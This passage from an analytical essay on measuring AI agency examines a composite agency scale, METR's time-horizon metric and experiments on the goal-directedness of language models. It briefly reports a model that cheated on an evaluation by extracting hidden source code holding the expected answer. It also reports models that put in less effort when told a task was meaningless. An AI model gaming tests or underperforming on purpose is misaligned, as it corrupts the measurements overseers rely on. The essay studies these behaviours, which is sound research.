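The evidence for Airi also differs from the evidence for the other five systems. Presgraves observed Airi for about eleven months, but scored the others from product documentation, published prompts and observed product behaviour as of May 2026, and calls those scores provisional. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, especially for idle behaviour, because someone who observes a system for most of a year will see it do things unprompted that a manual wouldn't mention. Airi is the only system that reaches Level 4 when idle and the only one observed this closely, so the table can't show whether that score is due to the system or the method.

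Airi runs partly on a timer, so its idle scores also depend on the distinction between a clock as a rule and a clock as a substrate. Presgraves says a rater who rejected the distinction would cap the affected idle scores at Level 2. If the cap applied to all six of Airi's 4s, its idle mean would fall from 3.86 to 2.14. Airi would still dominate Hermes, but its lead would shrink from 2.00 to 0.29.

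One of Presgraves's headline results, that Airi is the only system with a higher idle mean than active mean, is weaker still, because the difference comes entirely from one revised score. On 7 July 2026 the two means were equal, at 3.71. Nine days later Presgraves raised Airi's idle score for goal formation from 3 to 4, citing features released in June.

Agreement among raters wouldn't show that the scale measures agency. Presgraves concedes that the dimensions closely track the design of modern agents, and that high scores may partly reflect this. Some of the content seems remote from pursuing goals, such as modelling other people's emotions, which is part of social agency, and defending one's identity, which is part of self-awareness. Both affect the total because the dimensions are weighted equally. Presgraves offers no evidence that the seven dimensions have a common cause, or that the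 scores differ from what a measure of general capability would show. Presgraves recommends reading the scale as a structured description, and treats the separate scores as more meaningful than the means.

### The case for composites

Composite scores are still used in other fields after decades of this kind of criticism, with some justification, and governments use them constantly. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* covers scores that rank countries on matters such as industrial competitiveness and sustainable development, where few people suppose that one hidden quantity causes all the components. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) accept that building a composite score involves judgement at several stages, including the choice of components and weights. They ask builders to make those judgements openly and test how much the results depend on them.

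A Canadian index of economic well-being shows how this can work. It combines consumption, wealth, equality and economic security, and its makers switched to equal weights after critics complained of a bias against sustainability. CSLS's *An Assessment of Weighting Methodologies for Composite Indicators* (2012) compared several weighting schemes and used dominance rules to find the most robust ranking of countries across them. The same could be done for AI agents with little effort, and the results above suggest that much of the ranking would stay the same. Airi stays first under any positive weights. Hermes and Manus stay above both assistants in the active band.

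The Glasgow Coma Scale, used in medicine, supports composites within narrower limits. Clinicians rate an injured patient's eye, verbal and motor responses and add the ratings, for a total between 3 and 15. The ratings are ordinal, like Presgraves's, yet the total is widely used to decide who needs urgent care. *Those who speak survive* notes that patients with the same total, reached in different ways, have had different death rates. In a national sample of trauma patients, *Psychometric analysis of the Glasgow Coma Scale and its sub-scale scores* found the total consistent enough to support only three broad groups, such as mild, moderate and severe, which are still useful in an ambulance.

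Presgraves's active means also fall into three groups, with Airi at 3.71, the task agents between 2.29 and 2.43, and the assistants at 1.57 and 1.71. The task agents and the assistants remain separate unless temporal persistence is weighted at least five times as heavily as each other dimension. If independent raters reproduced the groups, a buyer or a regulator could reasonably use them to sort products initially, and ignore the second decimal place.

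The strongest defence of a composite is that it can help set priorities even if it doesn't describe a single property. A regulator with ten inspectors and a thousand deployed agents has to decide which to inspect first, and a profile with seven entries doesn't rank them. The regulator could publish a formula that gives most weight to the features it worries about, such as acting without approval and having access to payments. The weights would then be a policy, which people could dispute as they dispute the weights in a tax formula, and the score would indicate each agent's priority for inspection. For that purpose, the formula should also state whether strength on one feature can offset weakness on another, as it can in Presgraves's mean but not in Staufer and colleagues' four tests.

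People with different purposes would use different formulas, and so would rank the same systems differently. For example, an inspector worried about what agents do while their users are away would look only at the idle scores, where ChatGPT ranks above Claude Code.

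## METR's time horizon as a single number for autonomous work

A composite score needs weights because its components have no common unit. METR, a research non-profit, avoids that problem by measuring AI agents in hours. An agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the agent is expected to complete half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's chart of these horizons. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

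### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins by timing people on tasks from a set of 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts the task as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates instead.

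Next, an agent (a model in a scaffold) attempts each task several times, and each run counts as a pass or a failure. METR ignores how long the agent takes, which is usually much less than a person would need.

METR then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's odds of success are (*h*/*t*)^*β*. The odds are even when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The exponent *β* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

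Suppose agent A passes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4. The odds fall by a factor of four each time the tasks get four times longer, so *β* is 1 and the horizon is two hours. Agent B passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. Its odds fall by a factor of four only when the tasks get sixteen times longer, so *β* is 0.5 and the horizon is four hours.

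| Human time for the task | Agent A's predicted success | Agent B's predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 59% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 41% |

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success. It is 30 minutes for A and 15 minutes for B. A therefore ranks higher by the 80% horizon even though B ranks higher by the 50% horizon, because A does better on tasks shorter than an hour and B does better on longer ones.

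If every agent's curve has the same slope, the curves can't cross, and the agents rank in the same order at every level of reliability. In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR compared several kinds of curve, and the version with one slope for all agents best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. This may be only because there are too few tasks to estimate a separate slope for each agent. Still, it is some evidence that a single ranking suits these agents and tasks, and nobody has offered similar evidence for the composite scores.

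### The estimates and their uncertainty

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method and applied it to AI models released since 2019, using 170 tasks. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every six to seven months. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach a month of human work, or 167 hours, in 2030.

Later estimates were much higher and much less certain. METR first put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task set, and the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes, though the model had not changed. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* reports that the same revision cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

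By March, METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. None of its tasks took a person more than 30 hours, so METR had little evidence of the task length at which the strongest models' success rates would fall below 50%.

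METR published a further update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

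Barry's March analysis shows how much a single estimate can depend on reasonable choices. Other plausible curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Excluding METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. About a fifth of individual human timings are off by more than a factor of three, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%. Barry still thinks the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty.

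In one check, Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. Because the altered agent gets a lower score despite doing at least as well as the real one on every task, the horizon isn't reliable even as an ordinal scale. If the slope is fixed in advance, extra successes can only raise the horizon, which is another reason to prefer one slope for all agents.

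The trend is more robust than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. For example, overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. But an error that grew with task length could change the doubling time. Such an error might arise if more skilled people had done the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

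### Two hours of a person's work

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, wrote for METR about the measure's limits. The horizon is the amount of sequential human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently. An agent with a two-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours, or it might run for a day and fail.

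METR's time horizon also doesn't mean that a person can safely hand over every shorter task, because some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't estimate a 99% horizon with its current tasks. Kwa thinks this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work automated. The agent may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer.

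A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take two hours for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and they involve no back-and-forth with a colleague. A three-year horizon is therefore hard to interpret, because few people work on a project for three years without talking to anyone.

A horizon measured on software doesn't necessarily carry over to other work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own data on AI performance on work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations came from scores on a general capability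 index, so the comparison is better evidence about the forecasts than about METR's measurements.

### Hours, doublings and ability

Hours of human work form a ratio scale, so a four-hour task takes a person twice as long as a two-hour task. But an agent with a four-hour horizon doesn't necessarily have twice the ability or agency of one with a two-hour horizon. The hours measure how long the tasks take people, and using them to measure the agent requires further argument.

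Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that measuring capability in hours leads to absurd results. Lewis uses METR's later figures of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step between these two versions would be a bigger advance than all progress up to Opus 4.5. The table adds GPT-4, which has a horizon of 4 minutes according to Nguyen and Fithian, and also shows each horizon as the number of doublings above one minute.

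| Model | Horizon in minutes | Gain in minutes | Horizon in doublings | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | | 2.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 293 | 289 | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 | 426 | 9.5 | 1.3 |

The models rank in the same order on both scales, but the second gain is larger in minutes, while the first is nearly five times as large as the second in doublings. Steady doubling appears as a steepening curve on a chart of hours and as a straight line on a chart of doublings. The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore true of the horizon in hours, but whether it is true of capability depends on which scale represents capability.

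Lewis concedes that comparing the two Claude models might be unfair, because the estimates are so noisy for horizons that long. On the 80% horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was only about 40% as large as all the earlier gains combined. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models. Each time a quantity doubles, it gains as much as it had in total before, so any steadily doubling measure will make the latest few months look like the biggest advance ever.

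Lewis suggests that the time horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. An adult can recall a product from the multiplication table almost instantly, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics. A doctoral student could answer it vastly faster, but we wouldn't usually say that the student was thousands of times better at mathematics. If models pass steadily more of METR's tasks, their horizon in hours will therefore grow exponentially. In METR's data, each additional 6% of tasks passed corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

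The unit also depends on whom METR times. On some tasks from maintaining METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors it hired. If METR had timed only experts with that advantage on every task, a ten-hour horizon would have been a one-hour horizon. The number of doublings between any two models would be the same, but forecasts of when the horizon will reach a particular length, such as a month, would change.

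Lewis thinks it helps only a little to reply that time is the right measure of ability because employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, an agent that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful. But while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects on productivity ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. The engineers' output depended on many things other than the length of task a model could finish.

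Lewis argues convincingly against reading hours directly as ability. But the argument doesn't establish that doublings are the correct scale, because it relies on our sense that one new version can't outweigh decades of progress, and that sense could be wrong. Forecasters can't avoid the question of scale, because they need to know how the trend continues. Kwa points out that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing how much harder or easier each further doubling gets can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

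### Whether every doubling is the same step

In METR's formula, the horizon appears only in the ratio *h*/*t*. If all agents share one slope, doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. With a slope of 1, odds of 1 to 4 on one task would become 1 to 2, and odds of 3 to 1 on another would become 6 to 1. This regularity could support an interval scale, but it might not hold for real agents.

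METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models by allowing any smooth curve that never falls. The curve they found is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take a person half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take two minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

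To check that the bend was real, they fitted the curves to some families of tasks and predicted the results on the rest. Both of their statistical models did better than METR's shared-slope model on all twelve accuracy measures. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest AI models, so the correction affects the earlier part of the trend more than its latest points.

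Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score, called a Rasch score, for each AI model. Raising the score by a given amount multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. The score doesn't assume a straight-line relationship between human time and difficulty. After rescaling, the Rasch scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own recalculated horizons did. METR's numbers may therefore work better as ability scores than as lengths of time. When plotted in doublings, they also come close to an interval scale, as long as "ability" means the odds of passing tasks like METR's.

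Lewis sees that qualification as the whole difficulty. A Rasch score may measure success on test questions well, but equal differences in score need not be equal differences in the ability the questions were meant to test. Nguyen and Fithian don't claim otherwise. They list five questions about the validity of a horizon and assume favourable answers to three: whether the tasks represent real work, whether one number for each AI model and one for each task are enough, and whether human time has a consistent and relevant meaning. Their study covers the other two, which are whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal differences mean the same thing across the scale. They also warn that the nearly straight relation might bend again for tasks longer than those in the current set.

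### Success at assigned tasks

The time horizon describes a model in a particular scaffold, which METR selects after trying the model on a small set of practice tasks. Some of what people mean by agency contributes to the time horizon. METR's typical multi-hour task resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and an agent has to keep pursuing the goal and remember what it has already tried. METR doesn't count many small jobs as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks.

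But success also takes knowledge and skill, which the horizon doesn't separate from persistence. An agent might fail a ten-hour security task because it loses track of the goal or because it doesn't know enough about encryption. Lewis notes that the logarithm of the horizon correlates fairly well with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This correlation gives little reason to think the horizon measures anything distinct from general capability. METR presents the horizon as a measure of capability, so this is a problem only when others treat it as a measure of agency.

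The time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent starts actions by itself. METR assigns the task at the start of every run, so an agent that never did anything unprompted would not score lower for it. The horizon also doesn't measure what the agent is permitted to do. Suppose a company puts the same agent in two products, one that asks the user before running each command and one that works overnight with access to a bank account. The second product is far more autonomous in use, but the agent's horizon is the same in both. Conversely, a simple script can run unsupervised for ten years, restarting a server whenever it fails, and still be unable to do any of METR's longer tasks.

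Cheating is another reason the horizon is an imperfect measure of agency. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts. Counting them as failures lowers an agent's horizon for finding unintended solutions, even though this may be a sign of greater agency. But if testers count them as successes, the horizon no longer shows which tasks the agent can do properly.

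A defender of the measure can reply that many decisions about risk depend on capability, which the measure does cover. A user can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon by switching off approval prompts or connecting it to a new account, but capability limits what the agent could do after such a change. If an attack needs weeks of skilled work and an agent rarely completes even an hour of it, the agent can't carry out the attack alone, whatever its permissions. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that inform assessments of autonomy-related risks, and a developer deciding whether to release a model has good reason to want to know its time horizon.

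This reply is sound for harms that take long, skilled work, but many harms don't. An agent with a five-minute horizon and the wrong permissions can delete a company's database. A 50% success threshold may also be wrong for a risk decision, since an attacker can try several times. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks near its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so retrying would have helped only with the rest. Assessors therefore need the success rate on each task as well as the horizon, and need to know which tasks resemble the attack they are worried about.

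## Experiments that measure goal-directedness apart from capability

A test that scores only results, such as METR's time horizon, doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked a skill or because it had the skill and didn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two kinds of failure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. In one of their tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks, using a measuring tool that gave noisy readings. It measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without them, which made the result worse than it could have been.

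Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". They calculate it from three results on the same task:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

The return is the agent's average score on the task. The random return is what it would get by choosing actions at random, and the full-use return is what it would get by fully using its capabilities. If random choices earn 12 points, the agent earns 16, and full use would earn it 18, its goal-directedness is (16 − 12)/(18 − 12), or about 0.67. A weaker agent that earns 14 points, and could not earn more, has a goal-directedness of 1, so it is more goal-directed even though it does worse at the task.

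A value of 0 means the agent performs at chance, and a negative value means it does worse. A value above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent could do.

### Stacking blocks

Nobody can directly observe how well an agent would perform if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate this by splitting a task into subtasks and testing the model on each one alone. Their four composite tasks all involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high.

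| Composite task | What the model has to do | Subtasks that estimate its capability |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimate one block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Read the blocks' heights and name the most even way to split them into two towers | Think of possible splits, evaluate them, pick the best |
| Plan and execute | Work out the most even split and build it | The three above, and build a specified pair of towers |
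| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

For the information gathering task, each simulation takes the blocks from a real run and adds errors to their heights, drawn from the model's own attempts at estimating heights. It picks the two blocks that look tallest with these errors and records their true combined height. The average over 10,000 simulations is the full-use return. In the plan and execute task, each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and the model sometimes receives an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia, which makes the task harder.

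In March and April 2025 the researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each task and subtask 30 times, with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not fully use their capabilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

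The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This is weaker evidence than four unrelated tasks would give, because three of the four require the model to split blocks into even towers.

Goal-directedness was only weakly related to task success. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when given only that task, but they did no better than the other models on the Plan and Execute task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. The formula divides by estimated capability, which would weaken the relation to capability whatever the formula measured. This makes the result less convincing as discriminant evidence, which the time horizon lacks.

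Two other measures partly matched the ranking by goal-directedness. In the first, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down partway through, and could then rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild gave the same order except among the Gemini models. The second was the median number of measurements a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. This gave the same order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average number matched much less well, partly because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

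Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" modestly improved its information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its information gathering worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of full use of its capabilities. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, later tried ten such prompts on five models. Calling a task meaningless or futile reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouragement, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, had mixed effects. They also asked the models to rate their own motivation. The ratings fell into a "want" factor and an "able" factor, but these correlated at 0.66, so the ratings did not separate willingness from ability very well.

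These results describe models that are now old, and Nahum and colleagues tested the same generation. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the environment's replies. The block tasks may also be too easy to rank newer models. The forum post *GDM paper* notes that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 were already above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves later models little room to do better.

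### Other reasons for falling short

A model could do every subtask well and still lack the ability to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tested a small Llama 3 model on problems with several steps. Among problems where it could do each step separately, it failed to combine them in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the task. Reasoning models did not always close this gap. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also treats carrying out a long plan as a separate capability. It isolated this capability by giving models the plan and all the facts, so that they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total.

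Everitt and colleagues reply that their models nearly always had the right idea about how to approach the composite tasks, although on three of the four they needed a nudge to look beyond their first arrangement. To check whether long conversations caused the shortfall, the researchers also led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the composite task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. But the researchers told the models which block to measure next, so the models didn't have to organise the work themselves. Difficulty organising long work could still explain part of the gap, and most people would call that a lack of capability. It explains the missing measurements less convincingly, because taking another measurement needs only one short command.

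The method also assumes that models try harder on the subtasks than on the whole task. If a model is careless on both, the researchers underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the example above, if the agent could really earn 20 points but carelessness on the subtasks led researchers to put its full-use return at 18, it would score 0.67 instead of 0.5. This is a real worry because the researchers use the height-estimation subtask to find out how well a model can measure, but also count its measurements there as a sign of how hard it tries. A model that stops after one reading in both the subtask and the whole task could score 1.

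The results also depend on how researchers split a task, because one split may reveal a skill that the model failed to use and another may miss it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model with full marks on one split may not be fully goal-directed. They think the best evidence comes from tasks that a model can solve only by using all its capabilities. They also excluded runs that the model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models, but getting sidetracked or stuck may itself be a failure of goal-directedness.

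Two models could get the same low value, such as 0.67, by falling short in different ways. One that always stops after one measurement behaves as if it had a competing goal, such as saving effort, while one that sometimes takes ten and sometimes none does not seem to pursue any goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) offers a way to distinguish these cases by dividing a model's errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which differs from run to run.

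### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2024) use a different definition, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

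Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that wants the cheese might be skilled or clumsy, so the researchers make a separate prediction for each possible success rate. Each prediction is as random as that rate allows, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. They keep the prediction that best fits the mouse's actual choices and calculate the average logarithm of the probability it gave to those choices.

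Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns that a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random prediction gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its choices just as well.

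This measure does not separate goal-directedness from capability. Suppose one mouse always wants the cheese but often confuses left and right, and another never confuses them but only sometimes wants the cheese. If both reach the cheese 60% of the time, both score 0.02. On Everitt and colleagues' formula, the first mouse scores 1 because it does as well as it can. The second scores 0.2 because it could have succeeded every time, and its improvement over chance was only a fifth of what was possible.

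MacDermott and colleagues found the same dependence on performance in their experiments. In a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, its goal-directedness score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. For agents that played perfectly, the score also fell as the goal covered more squares, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The maximum score also rises with the number of choices. A mouse that makes ten two-way choices could score up to 6.9, so scores from different tasks are not directly comparable.

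Researchers can use the measure without knowing the goal beforehand, by searching many possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. But they have to restrict the search, because any fixed pattern of actions is perfectly explained by a goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would therefore not be very informative.

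In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese at all, or relief from hunger. All three goals predict the same run, and their predictions differ only if the situation changes, for example if someone swaps the cheese for other food. Rajcic and Søgaard think a measurement shows how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, not a property of the system alone.

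The objection is strongest when researchers are trying to discover an unknown goal. When they assign the goal and publish the scoring rule, as in the block experiments, others can at least check the result, but it applies only to that goal. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how people and animals balance an explicit goal against saving energy. They argue that it is still worth knowing how motivated a model is to pursue the goal it was given. That seems right, but a model with low goal-directedness towards building tall towers may still be highly goal-directed towards brevity.

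### Looking inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of generating a rule for acting. One picks a rule at random. The other generates a random reward and picks a rule that earns nearly as much of it as possible. They measure a rule's goal-directedness by dividing the probability that the reward-based method produces it by the probability that the random method does. To estimate this ratio, they train a classifier to guess which method produced a rule. With equal numbers of rules from each method, a rule that the classifier gives an 80% probability of being reward-based has a ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). In small artificial environments, rules with high ratios tended to avoid staying in one place and to keep more options within reach.

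To apply the idea to a language model, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies got feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one random token per answer. They treated the copies with sparse feedback as more goal-directed, because rare rewards should favour looking further ahead. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even after training on different mathematics problems. But the copies with sparse feedback got much less feedback overall, so the classifier may have detected how much the training had changed them. The experiment did not independently check whether either group pursued a goal.

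Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The model navigated grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, seeing the whole grid as text and choosing one move at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

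A useless key did affect the model. When it needed a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Counting only arrivals at the goal would not reveal this, because the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

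The researchers then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions, but it located walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The model may therefore have been heading for the goal using a faulty map, which would be a failure of capability rather than goal-directedness.

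This is a promising way to separate the two, but the 57.9% figure calls for some caution. Some matches will be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves are optimal whenever the goal lies diagonally across open squares. If the reconstruction accurately captured the model's beliefs, the model's moves should fit it better than the real grid, but about 87% were optimal on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstruction. Arghal and colleagues think the reconstruction fit less well because they reduced an imprecise position to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but it also gave each move more chances to count as optimal.

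They also edited the model's internal activity to see whether its moves would change. The moves changed only when they edited all the layers together, not a single layer. So the probe can decode a map from the model's activity, but the experiments don't establish that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) found stronger causal evidence in a model that writes code. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B a list of steps, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. The output of 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier text to the current point, represented the next step before the model began writing it. When they copied that output into a program in another programming language, the model wrote the same step there in up to 96% of cases. When they changed the information that a larger set of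 250 heads took from the instructions, the model switched to a different step about 94% of the time.

The model kept rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code written so far, and did not seem to hold on to the goal as it worked. Sen Sharma and colleagues point out that some theories of intention would count this as having a goal, while others require one continuous commitment. They also found that models of this size do not reliably persist when they meet an obstacle. Their experiment shows that something inside the model represents a goal and guides its actions, but doesn't measure how fully the model uses its capabilities for that goal.

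### One number for one component

Everitt and colleagues' formula comes closer to a scalar than the other measures, because for a given task it places any two models on a line from chance performance to full use of their capabilities, unless a model's best effort would be no better than chance, in which case the formula divides by zero. The distances on the line also depend on how the task awards points. If the agent in the first example earned the square of its points, its goal-directedness would fall from 0.67 to 0.62, though its behaviour would be the same. Centimetres are a natural unit for scoring towers, but many tasks have no such unit.

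For goal-directedness to be a scalar in general, models would have to rank in roughly the same order on other goals and in other environments. The similar order across the four block tasks is some evidence that they would, but a model that is highly goal-directed with blocks could be much less so in legal research. Everitt and colleagues say they chose blocks because the setting is simple and familiar but still involves gathering information, thinking and acting. They would ideally test hundreds of tasks across tens of domains before treating goal-directedness as a robust construct.

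Even then, the score would measure only one component of agency. A thermostat that switches the heating on whenever it should makes full use of its capabilities, so it would score 1, higher than most of the language models. Anyone comparing agents would need to report capability separately.

More goal-directedness is not always better either. The formula would not penalize an agent for measuring each block 500 times, even though this would waste its user's money. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a statistical model for tendencies that can cause failure when they are too strong or too weak. The usual model for capabilities is the special case of this model with no upper limit. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on this with test questions that place a system's tendencies on a scale from −3 to +3.

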